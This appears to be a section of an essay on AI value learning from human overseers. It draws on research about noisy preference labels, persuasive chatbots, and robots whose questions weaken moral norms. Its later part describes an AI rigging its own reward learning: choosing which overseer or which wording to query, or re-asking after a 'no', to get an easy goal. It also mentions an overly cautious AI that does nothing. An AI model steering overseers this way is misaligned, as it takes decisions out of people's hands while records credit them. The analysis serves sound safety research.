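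Replacing human raters with AI judges does not clearly help. Wu told 15 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, that they had chosen a reply they had rejected. With their earlier answers still in view, nine corrected the mistake almost every time. When Wu instead pressed the models to reconsider, a typical model gave up its original choice 91 per cent of the time. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a question about someone's preferences had no determinate answer, the models tested filled one in using predictable assumptions, such as alphabetical order. An explicit "uncertain" option fixed this only in some settings.

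### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also examined what happens when a reward model learns from wrong labels. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons of AI replies that the AI company Anthropic had published, reversed a fraction of the labels at random, and trained two models on them, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then measured the reward margin, the average amount by which a preferred reply outscores a rejected one. Reversing 16 per cent of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and reversing 33 per cent halved the larger one's.

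Developers usually check a model's accuracy, meaning how often it scores the preferred reply higher, but accuracy fell only slightly when labels were reversed. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and with 30 per cent reversed it fell by 4.5 points.

The formula that turns choices into rewards helps to explain this. Suppose 90 per cent of raters prefer reply A to reply B, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.2. Reversing a fifth of the labels at random changes A's share of the wins:

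0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A share of 74 per cent corresponds to a difference of about 1.0. The model has lost more than half the signal, but it still scores A above B, so its accuracy on this pair is unchanged.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels in two further ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins (clear cases) or those with the smallest (close calls). Reversing the clear cases left the signal largely intact, while reversing the close calls nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, reversing close calls changed which reply came out ahead in 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 23 per cent for clear cases. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information, changed it in 44 per cent.

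Wu's explanation is that close calls supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. During training, each label pushes the model's scores with a strength that depends on how surprising the label is:

push = 1 − the model's current probability that the labelled winner wins

A clear pair that the model already predicts with 95 per cent confidence has a push of 0.05, while an evenly matched pair has a push of 0.5. Once the model has learned the clear pairs, most of the remaining push comes from closely matched ones, and wrong labels on those push the model the wrong way. This can't be the whole explanation, since a clear pair with a reversed label has a stronger push of 0.95. Wu measured the damage but did not isolate its cause.

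The result matters because people are least consistent on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same reply 74 per cent of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 59 per cent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample was only 75 comparisons, but the researchers considered the slight preferences so unreliable that they left them out when testing their models.

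Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate replies. With half the labels reversed, a model trained on the original labels rated the picks no better than random ones. The damaged model's own scores kept rising with more candidates, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the replies were steadily improving. The damaged model apparently relied on surface features instead, and tended to score longer replies higher.

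In ordinary rating work nobody swaps the choices, so the system records what the rater actually picked, and Wu's two results together don't show that 91 per cent of labels are wrong. Wu's participants agreed with the labels in the Anthropic dataset only 56 per cent of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close calls. The experiment reversed labels deliberately, whereas made-up answers may follow other patterns. Most of the replies were about everyday matters. Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues asked anyone to apply a concept whose usual features no longer occurred together, so applying their results to the care home is an inference.

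### Would a better model of noise be enough?

Statisticians could reply that they already have ways to deal with unreliable ratings. A reward model can estimate how erratic or lenient each rater is and how hard each item is to judge, then adjust for both. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view and accept that such methods exist. They also concede that if someone chooses A over B in three-quarters of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A.

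They argue that the four types of rating need different treatment, and that a single measure of noise doesn't distinguish them. A non-attitude contains no view to recover, and a constructed answer contains one only relative to how the question was asked. They add that inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were more permissive, so their errors do not cancel out.

The second point is weaker, because a model that estimates each rater's leniency could correct for permissive raters. The first is harder to answer, because unreliable preferences and missing ones can look the same, as the changed answers in Jenke and King illustrate. A richer model can represent either, but one rating per person doesn't provide the data needed to distinguish them.

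### Asking again

The obvious way to get such data is to ask the same person many times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people decide which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in things like years of life gained and time on the waiting list. In the larger of two studies, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and the researchers varied the order of presentation to make the repeats harder to notice.

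On the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, the 52 participants chose the patient they usually favoured at least 99 per cent of the time. On the three disputed pairs, they did so between 86 and 88 per cent of the time. Someone who chooses their usual favourite 86 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), close to Jenke and King's 23 per cent.

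Up to twenty answers per pair also show differences between individuals. On the disputed pairs, some participants always chose the same patient and others split their answers evenly. An even split could come from someone with no view or from someone torn between two things she cares about. Participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair, whereas careless guesses would probably have been quicker. They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Both findings suggest that many participants were torn.

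Asking a nurse about the same resident twenty times is impractical, but a few repeats cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that this would add about $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project.

Changed answers need not mean that the first ones were made up. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old ones, but the two sets of new scores correlated 0.68 with each other. The annotators may have come to understand the task better, or at least more similarly. In Shvets's (2026) *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments twice, months apart, and labelled each segment's role in the story.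 The boundaries were much the same both times, but the labels differed. This was only one person, but it shows that someone can be consistent about what happened in a case and still change how they label it.

Consistent ratings can also mislead. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar pairs of AI replies were. Each annotator gave much the same ratings when the pairs were shown again in reverse order. But agreement between annotators about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They may have had different but settled ideas of what counts as similar. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference, because each rater will answer consistently.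 Researchers have to interview raters about how they read the question, or check whether particular items work differently for different groups.

A nurse who has always taken consent to mean present willingness would pass too. She would not be making up her answer, because she held that view before the AI asked and it follows from an admissible reading of the word. The nurse who goes by signed statements would pass for the same reason. The AI would then have two steady, sincere and opposite answers, and repeating the question would not show that the concept supports either one.

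### Changing the question

Rewording a question should reveal answers that depend on its phrasing, provided the two versions mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues reject asking whether a reply is "accurate and complete" as a rewording of whether it is "accurate", because it adds a second standard. They do accept "How dangerous is this prompt?" as a rewording of a question about harmfulness. But a cruel message can be harmful without being dangerous, and a rater who notices this will fail the test by answering the two questions differently, even though both answers are reasonable.

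The rewording test works best when the overseers' concept is intact, which is when it is least needed. When the concept has splintered, there may be no neutral way to reword a question. "Does the resident agree to treatment?" draws attention to her present willingness, while "Has she authorised treatment?" draws attention to the document she signed. A nurse who says yes to the first and no to the second may be answering two different questions correctly.

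Reordering the replies avoids this difficulty because their wording stays the same. Switching two replies will expose a rater who prefers whichever one is on the left, but not a rater whose made-up answer depends on something the switch doesn't change, such as the length of a reply or a single alarming word.

Another test checks whether a person answers related cases consistently, as someone with a real view is expected to. But a nurse would also pass if the first answer was arbitrary and the rest followed from it, as the prices did in Ariely and colleagues' experiments.

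An experiment on a group could detect the influence of an arbitrary starting point. The care home could give half of its nurses, chosen at random, a first case that favours present wishes and the other half one that favours signed documents. If the two halves then disagreed about later cases, the first case must have influenced some of the nurses. But the experiment would not identify which nurses had a view beforehand.

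The same test can also fail people who do have a view. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) points out that people sometimes care about a set of decisions as a whole. Suppose a nurse wants the home's two wings to get equal shares of a visiting therapist's time. She may choose a resident from the east wing today and one from the west wing tomorrow, although their needs are identical. Her answers look contradictory when each case is considered alone, and a system that considers them that way will misread her principle or miss it.

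### Letting people say they are torn

A simpler approach is to offer "no settled answer" as a reply. Flanigan and Si re-examined interviews in which 20 people had talked through decisions about who should get a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". A form with only two options would have recorded that choice the same way as an easy one.

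Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict, where strong considerations pull in opposite directions, from indifference, where nothing much is at stake. In their model, each consideration has a weight w and favours one option by some amount d, which is positive for the first option and negative for the second. Two sums describe the choice:

total pull = sum of w × |d|

net pull = sum of w × d

Suppose a nurse gives equal weight, 0.5, to the resident's present wishes and to her signed refusal. If her wishes favour antibiotics by 0.8 and the refusal favours comfort care by 0.7, the weighted pulls are 0.40 and 0.35, so the total pull is 0.75 and the net pull is 0.05. Now suppose the choice is between two flavours of syrup, where her wishes favour one by 0.1 and the refusal has no bearing. The total and net pull are then both 0.05. The usual reward formula depends only on the net pull, so it treats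 both choices as the same near-tie, even though the first is agonising and the second is trivial.

In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision helped a system learn their weights faster. In one typical setting, the system came close to the true weights after about 25 questions, while a system that forced a choice was less accurate even after 100. A single "undecided" option worked about as well as separate options for conflict and indifference. Forcing a choice did the most harm when simulated people resolved their indecision by favouring whichever candidate resembled themselves. The system's decisions were then only slightly worse on average, but its worst error was 39 per cent as large as the largest possible error.

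The simulated people reported their indecision fairly accurately, but Flanigan and Si warn that real people might overuse the option to save effort. More importantly for splintered concepts, every simulated person had true weights, so a report of indecision usefully showed that the weighted considerations nearly balanced. If a nurse has never settled how to weigh a signature against present willingness, there may be no weights behind her indecision, in which case the system would be making up any weights it inferred.

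The option also depends on people recognising when they have no settled answer. Some people will not, such as Raffman's speakers who confidently draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, or the raters in Sommers's studies who were sure that a deceived person had consented.

### What choices leave out

Wang argues that people's choices rarely reveal whether they found the options incommensurable or equal, or were uncertain about them. Suppose a traveller who likes Barcelona's architecture and Lisbon's prices books a trip to Lisbon. She may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily because she found neither city better, or started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over. Her booking is the same in all three cases, so an AI that learns from bookings will record a preference for Lisbon each time.

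The small-improvement argument suggests a way to learn more from people's choices, but people choose partly at random, so a single trial proves little. Suppose that slightly improving one of two options would raise the rate at which someone chooses it from 50 to 73 per cent if the options were equal, but leave it at 50 if they were incommensurable. By the usual statistical standards, telling these cases apart would take about 35 independent answers from the same person. Even then, a rate that stayed at 50 would not rule out ignorance.

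Adding "incommensurable" to the form, alongside "equal", would not easily solve this either. Wang points out that respondents would have to reliably distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference, which takes careful thought about the concepts. Training enough people to do this for a large survey is, in Wang's view, hardly feasible. Developers could use a small group of experts instead, but the experts would not represent the public, and Wang doubts they would have the democratic standing to speak for it.

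This objection is weaker inside a single care home, where someone could spend ten minutes explaining the options to the staff. A nurse could then say whether she lacks a fact, thinks the plans are equally good, or finds that neither is better. Her report would tell the AI more than her choice alone. But she would still be reporting her own state of mind, and people's explanations of their choices in Wu's experiment give some reason to be cautious about such reports.

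## How can an AI's question steer the answer?

A nurse with no settled view of the resident's consent has to form her answer from whatever is on her mind, including the AI's question. Its wording may remind her of the garden or the signed statement. A question can also imply something. If the AI asks whether the resident should have her antibiotics as tablets or as syrup, the nurse may reasonably assume that somebody has already dealt with the refusal.

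An AI can influence her like this by accident. It may also benefit from doing so, because it will act on her answer.

### Which computer should the robot knock over?

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) tested whether a robot's question could change what people consider acceptable. They showed 58 Americans a video of a humanoid robot in a laboratory, where a colleague's experiment had been running on a computer all night. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the laboratory's two computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible).

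Half of them next saw a person tell the robot to inspect "the computer", and the robot asked whether to inspect the one on the left or the right. The other half saw the same exchange with "knock over" in place of "inspect". Everyone then gave their ratings again. The people who saw the "knock over" exchange now judged knocking over a computer more permissible than the other group did, by about one standard deviation (plausible range about 0.5 to 1.6, from a small sample). They also became more inclined to think that the robot saw nothing wrong with it.

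A robot can seem willing to knock over a computer, without ever saying that this is acceptable, by asking which one to knock over. Jackson and Williams trace the problem to how robot software handles ambiguity. The software asks for clarification as soon as a phrase could refer to two things, before checking whether the request is permissible. A robot that would refuse to damage either computer may therefore still ask which one to damage. Listeners normally assume that people ask only for information they need, so they take the question as a sign that the robot is willing.

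This norm was clear. The instructions had told participants that robots should not intentionally damage property, and before they saw the exchange, participants rated knocking over a computer at only a little above 2. Their concept of damage had not broken down, yet one short exchange changed their judgement. An exchange might change people's judgement more when the concept is unsettled, but the experiment did not test that.

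Jackson and Williams mention that the ratings might instead have changed just because the person gave the command, or because participants heard about knocking over computers a second time. They also don't know what participants inferred. Some may have decided that the computers weren't valuable after all, or that the robot's makers had a good reason for allowing it to knock them over. Those people would have changed their beliefs about this laboratory without changing their view of damaging valuable equipment. In *Robot* (2018), an earlier text-only version, 60 people imagined giving the order themselves. Their ratings shifted in the same way, but the same alternative explanations apply.

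Jackson and Williams later developed a remedy, which they describe in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2022). Their robot simulates each interpretation of an ambiguous request and discards any that are forbidden or impossible. If several remain, it asks only about those. If one remains, it says that it is assuming that interpretation and proceeds. If none remain, it explains why it can't comply. For example, if someone says "Get the vase" and one of the two vases is too fragile for the robot to handle, the robot fetches the other and says why.

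To test this, they showed 80 people a video of someone alone in an office who tells the robot to steal the cash box. In one version, the robot asked whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, it said it could steal neither, because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal judged it less permissible for the robot to steal a box than people who saw the question did. The command was the same in both versions, so it alone can't explain the difference. But nobody gave a rating before watching, so the question may have weakened the norm or the refusal may have strengthened it.

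The remedy needs a list of forbidden actions. The care home's AI could use the list to avoid asking how best to force tablets on a resident who had refused them in writing and now spat them out. But it can't use the list to decide whether treating her is permissible, because that is what it is asking the nurses. The robot studies do suggest that it should ask whether to treat her before asking how.

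### What a conversation can change

An AI that discusses a case with an overseer has more opportunities to influence the answer than one that asks a single question. Recent experiments show how far chatbots can shift people's views when researchers tell them to change people's minds. An AI asking only for guidance may shift people's views much less.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for a stricter view of acts people had rated as fairly mild, and the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. It argued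 for leniency on acts they had rated as serious, and the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 6.8. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed.

The scores could have moved without any persuasion. Someone who gives an unusually high score will probably give a lower one next time, even if nobody argues with them, and unusually low scores tend to rise. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so this drift would look like persuasion. The comparison acts don't rule out this explanation, because their average was already near the middle, where upward and downward drift would cancel. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses did rule it out.

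They also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is indirect evidence, since someone can like a chatbot even when they know it is arguing with them. Opinions about how severely to punish the acts changed less consistently than opinions about how wrong they were. Similarly, a nurse might change her mind about whether treatment "respects consent" but not about what to do for the resident.

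The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's agreement with a statement by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by nearly 11. For one widely used model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

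Some of this change may be ordinary learning, since people heard facts new to them. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Small open models gained more when a second model, trained to predict how persuasive each reply would be, picked the best of at least a dozen candidates. This raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9.

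Effects on voting intentions seem to be smaller. In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, David Rand and colleagues had a chatbot argue for one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. Rand told Scientific American that the chatbot moved people by a couple of points out of 100. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the result may not apply to ordinary political life.

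Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some voters' assistants argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. Other voters used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no vote, these estimates correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

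The comparison somewhat overstates the single conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. But if about 40 per cent of the effect lasted a month, as in the British experiment, it would still be around 0.14 standard deviations, or four times that of the covert campaign. Velez and colleagues think the covert campaign failed mainly because the assistant had so few chances to bring up basic income. It never mentioned the subject to 40 per cent of the people in that group.

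An AI that asks a question does not have this problem, since the question itself raises the subject with the overseer. In this respect a question is more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of passing remarks, but an AI asking for guidance has not been instructed to persuade anyone.

Velez and colleagues found only weak signs that people with firm views resist persuasion better. The covert effect did not depend on how far people started from the middle of the scale, and the open conversation may have moved people with more extreme views a little less, depending on the method of analysis. But distance from the middle is a poor measure of whether someone has a settled view. Someone may choose the middle after weighing both sides carefully, or tick "strongly agree" without ever having thought about basic income.

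### Choosing which parent to ask

An AI that does better when its overseers give one answer rather than another has a reason to influence them, even if nobody instructs it to. Stuart Armstrong studied this problem with researchers at the AI company DeepMind before he wrote about splintering. Their paper *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an AI that learns its goal while already pursuing it. Such an AI judges a plan by the reward function it expects to have learned by the end, so it has a reason to prefer learning a goal that is easy to achieve.

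In their main example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever career that parent names. Banking is the easier career to succeed in. A child who has learned to want banking gets a reward of 10, and a child who has learned to want medicine gets 1. The value of asking a parent is therefore:

value of asking = 10 × P(parent says "banker") + 1 × P(parent says "doctor")

How the child should choose depends on what the child already believes about the parents. Armstrong and colleagues consider three possibilities:

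| What the child believes | Ask mother | Ask father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker" and father will say "doctor" | 10 | 1 | riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the family, and asking either of them reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if it works like this. Formally, let h be everything the AI has done and observed, and let w be a possible state of the world. The process is uninfluenceable if each world fixes the probability of each reward function R, whatever the AI does, so that the AI only has to work out which world it is in:

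P(R | h) = sum over all w of P(R | w) × P(w | h)

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. This process is riggable, meaning that the AI's actions can change the reward function it should expect to learn. Suppose the mother also deducts one point for her advice. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while becoming a doctor earns only 1. Yet the deduction makes asking her worse whichever career is right. A would-be banker who avoided it would have 10 points instead of 9, and a would-be doctor would have 1 instead of 0. The child accepts this certain loss in order to learn the reward function that is easier to score well on.

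If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing either parent, so the process is not riggable. But it is still influenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will become certain that banking is right after asking the mother, or that medicine is right after asking the father, even though no fact about the family could make both conclusions correct.

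Armstrong and colleagues show that this can matter even when the average result is fixed. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing AI plays white or black, and the AI's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI can reverse this goal so that it will want its opponent to win. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI now wants to lose, which is much easier. Similarly, an AI that couldn't change how often nurses say yes might still get them to say yes for the residents who are easiest to treat.

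The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid where the parents, some money and a stethoscope occupied different squares. When an agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it still went to ask her, because only her actual answer could make banking its goal. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and went straight to the money. Until it asked, it counted banking as half right, so the money was worth half of 10 to it, compared with 1 for the stethoscope if it asked.

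### One query in two wordings

In the care home, the questions "Does the resident agree to treatment?" and "Has she authorised treatment?" can correspond to the two parents, because the first brings to mind her present willingness and the second her signed refusal. Suppose the AI scores 10 if it learns that it should treat her and 1 if it learns that it should give comfort care, because recovery from pneumonia is easier to record than comfort.

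A nurse with a settled view gives the same answer to both questions. If the AI doesn't know which view she holds and considers both equally likely, each wording is worth 5.5. It gains nothing by choosing between them, and it learns something about her from her answer. A nurse without a settled view may say yes to one wording and no to the other. If the AI can predict this, the wordings are worth 10 and 1, so it will ask whether the resident agrees. The AI will then have followed an overseer's sincere answer, but it will have chosen the goal itself.

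Most staffs will include both kinds of nurse. Let u be the proportion with no settled view, and suppose that the rest are equally likely to favour either answer:

value of asking "does she agree?" = 5.5 × (1 − u) + 10 × u

value of asking "has she authorised it?" = 5.5 × (1 − u) + 1 × u

The AI gains 9u by choosing the convenient wording, where u is the fraction of nurses who are unsettled. That is 0.9 if one nurse in ten is unsettled and 9 if all of them are. So the AI has the strongest incentive to steer the answer when the overseers' concept has broken down, which is also when it has the most reason to ask.

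Like the parents whose answers are independent, a nurse who answers at random is harder to exploit, because neither wording makes a yes more likely. But an AI that may repeat its question can still steer the result by asking again only after a no. With one repeat, its chance of ending with a yes rises from one half to three-quarters, and the value of asking rises from 5.5 to 7.75. Repeating a question can help detect made-up answers, but the AI should not decide when to stop or which answers count.

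These calculations assume an AI that expects to be judged by whatever goal it ends up learning. When language models are trained, raters usually compare replies before the developers optimise the model against their ratings, so the model has less opportunity to steer the raters towards an easier goal. The care home's AI is closer to the child's position because it asks the staff questions and then acts on their answers. If developers reward it for completed care plans, training could favour wording that tends to produce easy plans, even if the AI doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

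The child and grid examples are deliberately simple and show what a perfect optimiser would do, so they aren't evidence that today's assistants choose their questions this way. The British political experiment shows that one part of the mechanism works, because a system can learn to predict which words will change a listener's mind and then select them.

### What she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to remove the incentive, using the example of a goal written in an envelope. An AI that must pursue the goal someone put in the envelope an hour ago can't change that goal. If it must pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. But if it must pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, writing its own is useless, because what it writes reveals nothing about what people would have written without it.

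To apply this generally, designers choose a default plan and define the right goal as whatever an AI following that plan would have learned:

P(R | w) = sum over all h of P(h | default plan, w) × P(R | h)

On the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would say if the agent did that. This definition stopped the strange behaviour. An agent that already knew she would say "banker" went straight to the money without asking, and one that knew she would say "doctor" fetched the stethoscope.

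The fix worked because the designers made the mother the authority. If they had chosen the father, the right career would have been whatever he would say, and nothing in the mathematics favours either parent. The care home could likewise instruct its AI to act on what the nurse would say if asked, "Has she authorised treatment?" The AI would then gain nothing by asking whether the resident agrees. But a nurse without a settled view would say no because of the wording, so whoever wrote the question would have made the choice instead of the AI. Picking one of the two wordings at random would stop both the AI and the designers from choosing, but the resident's treatment would then depend on chance.

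A mathematical result in the same paper shows how little the formal property guarantees. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same results on average, if one allows enough possible worlds. In the example with independent parents, the matching process assigns these goals:

- **Parents disagree:** half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's
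- **Both say "banker":** one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's
- **Both say "doctor":** one and a half times the doctor's reward minus half the banker's

The averages are correct, and the AI can't influence any of these goals. But two parents who both say "banker" haven't indicated that they want their child penalised for succeeding as a doctor.

In practice, the AI also has to predict an answer to a question that nobody asked, and designers have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for it to do so. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, the process is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging must work out a great deal in advance. This is hard to do for splintered concepts, because the trouble comes from cases that nobody anticipated. If the staff want to revise the AI's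 instructions after meeting such a resident, they have to accept some risk that the AI will influence the revision.

### Two ways to corrupt a value

Wei Dai, who raised the possibility that human values have no principled translation into a new ontology, has also described two ways AIs could damage those values. One could happen by accident, even if the AI is trying to help. Machine-learning systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and someone who searches for inputs that cause failures can usually find some. Dai expects human values to have similar weak points, because they make sense only in a limited range of situations. An AI that searches for whatever people like most might find these weak points instead. It could invent entertainment that people can't resist, or a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. It could also change people's circumstances so quickly that their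 values no longer make sense.

The other problem is that, in a world with many AIs, some people will have reason to use theirs to deliberately change what others value. Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage, because they can check whether a target has adopted the new values, and an AI can learn from that feedback. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which is much harder to specify or test. Refusing all outside contact would prevent manipulation by outsiders but also cut people off from conversations that might improve their values.

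In the Alignment Newsletter, the researcher Rohin Shah agreed that both problems were real and neglected but disagreed with Dai about what to do. Dai had suggested that AIs might learn from idealised humans living in safe and familiar surroundings, and ignore real people whose values had become corrupted. Shah would often rather trust real people who have something at stake than idealised ones who judge the situation from a distance. He doubted that AIs could make reliable philosophical progress without human feedback, and hoped instead to train overseers not to have these weaknesses. He saw deliberate corruption as one of many dangers from competing AI systems, and would prefer to avoid that competition altogether.

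The care home could follow Shah's advice by teaching nurses to notice when a question assumes its own answer. This might help with a question about tablets or syrup. It would probably help less when a nurse has no settled view, since the order and wording of questions swayed the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, despite their years of relevant training.

Shah also questioned the comparison between people and machine-learning systems. He expected people's quick judgements to fail in unfamiliar situations, but thought that explicit reasoning might help them notice when a situation was beyond their understanding. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and people can let a confidently made argument override a sound intuition. Dai doubted that this check would protect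 people from an AI much better than humans at finding persuasive arguments.

A reader raised a different objection, asking how a person's values could be mistaken about themselves. If someone's values rank two completely unfamiliar situations at random, the reader wanted to know by what standard that ranking is wrong. Dai had no definitive answer, but argued that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood, or one supported by a good philosophical argument, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. Dai considered randomly extrapolated values closer to the one caused by the cosmic ray.

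This objection has some force in the care home case. If the nurse had no view about consent and nothing else settled the question, the AI's wording did not replace a correct answer with an incorrect one, so it is hard to say what the wording corrupted. But an AI's preference for plans that are easy to score is a poor reason for deciding how to treat the resident, and if the records attribute the decision to the nurse, nobody will think to examine that reason.

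Dai also saw that an AI which took all this seriously would face choices it couldn't settle alone, and wouldn't know how to ask for help without the risk of corrupting the person it asked. It might be so cautious that it did nothing, or kept choosing options that seemed safe but served people badly. If it weren't cautious enough, it might change people's values while trying hard not to.

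## What can clarification accomplish when there is no answer to find?

An AI can estimate how much a query is worth before sending it. Suppose the care home's system gives equal weight to two readings of consent, one based on the resident's present willingness and the other on her signed refusal. Acting on the correct reading scores 10 points, and acting on the wrong one scores 0. If the system acts without asking, it will be right half the time and score 5 on average. If it asks and the nurse correctly tells it which reading is right, it will score 10. Asking is therefore worth 5 points.

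The nurse may be wrong, however. If her answer is right with probability q and the system follows it:

value of asking = 10q − 5

If a nurse is right three-quarters of the time, the query is worth 2.5. Suppose instead that she has no settled view and would answer yes to "Does the resident agree to treatment?" whichever reading is correct. Her answer is then right half the time, so the query is worth nothing. A system that assumes her answer is correct will still use q = 1 and calculate a gain of 5. If neither reading is correct, the formula doesn't apply, because there is no correct answer for her to give.

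Designers could improve the estimate by having the system predict how its wording will affect her. If the system is certain she will say yes, her answer gives it no new information, and a proper calculation would assign the query a value of zero. But the system would have to identify which nurses are unsettled, and it can't do that from one rating per nurse.

A query can also be worth sending when nobody learns anything from it. Suppose the day nurse gives a resident antibiotics because she is willing to take them, and the night nurse withholds them because she signed a refusal. She gets half the course, which overrides her refusal and may not cure her, so let that score 2 on either reading of consent. If the staff agree to follow one plan, it scores 10 on one reading and 0 on the other, or 5 on average. Agreeing gains them 3 points on average, even though they have learned nothing more about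 consent.

### Facts, parts and purposes

The simplest use of a query is to find out facts. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) described an early system that learned which facts to ask for. It worked with Delphi, a language model that classified short descriptions of actions as bad, OK or good. For each possible question, the system generated one hypothetical answer that would support Delphi's first judgement and one that would undermine it, then ran Delphi again with each answer. The further apart the two new judgements were, the higher the question scored. If someone has offered a person a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" scores much higher than "When did you offer it?", because the person could be a colleague or a toddler.

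The score is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If Delphi assigns 80 per cent to "good" for the colleague and 80 per cent to "bad" for the toddler, with the rest split evenly each time, the question scores about 0.45.

To train the system, Pyatkin and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write five questions about each of 6,425 situations. The workers had to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible, to prevent leading ones such as "Do you intend to give it to a kid?" Human raters compared the trained system with simpler ones on 500 situations and found more of its questions relevant and informative.

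A system like this in the care home would ask whether the resident ever revised her statement, but not which radio station she likes. But a question scores low whenever both imagined answers lead to the same judgement, whether that judgement is clearly favourable or evenly split. A system that finds no question worth asking therefore can't conclude that it knows enough. If its judgement stays split whatever facts it imagines, the difficulty may lie in the concept.

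The AI can then replace its question with narrower ones, such as whether the resident understood the statement when she signed it, whether she ever pushes the tablets away, and whether the law here binds doctors to such a statement. The staff or a lawyer can answer these. Sometimes the answers are all the staff need. If the law binds the home to the statement, they know what they have to do, whether or not they would call it respecting her consent. Otherwise they still have to weigh her signature against her present wishes, but they will know that they are choosing how much each should count and will have stopped looking for a hidden fact about the word "consent".

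It also helps to ask why anyone needs the classification. Hart's best-known example, which Zeifert quotes, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is unclear. Roller skates are probably fine if the council wanted to keep the park quiet, but they may not be if it wanted to stop people from running into small children.

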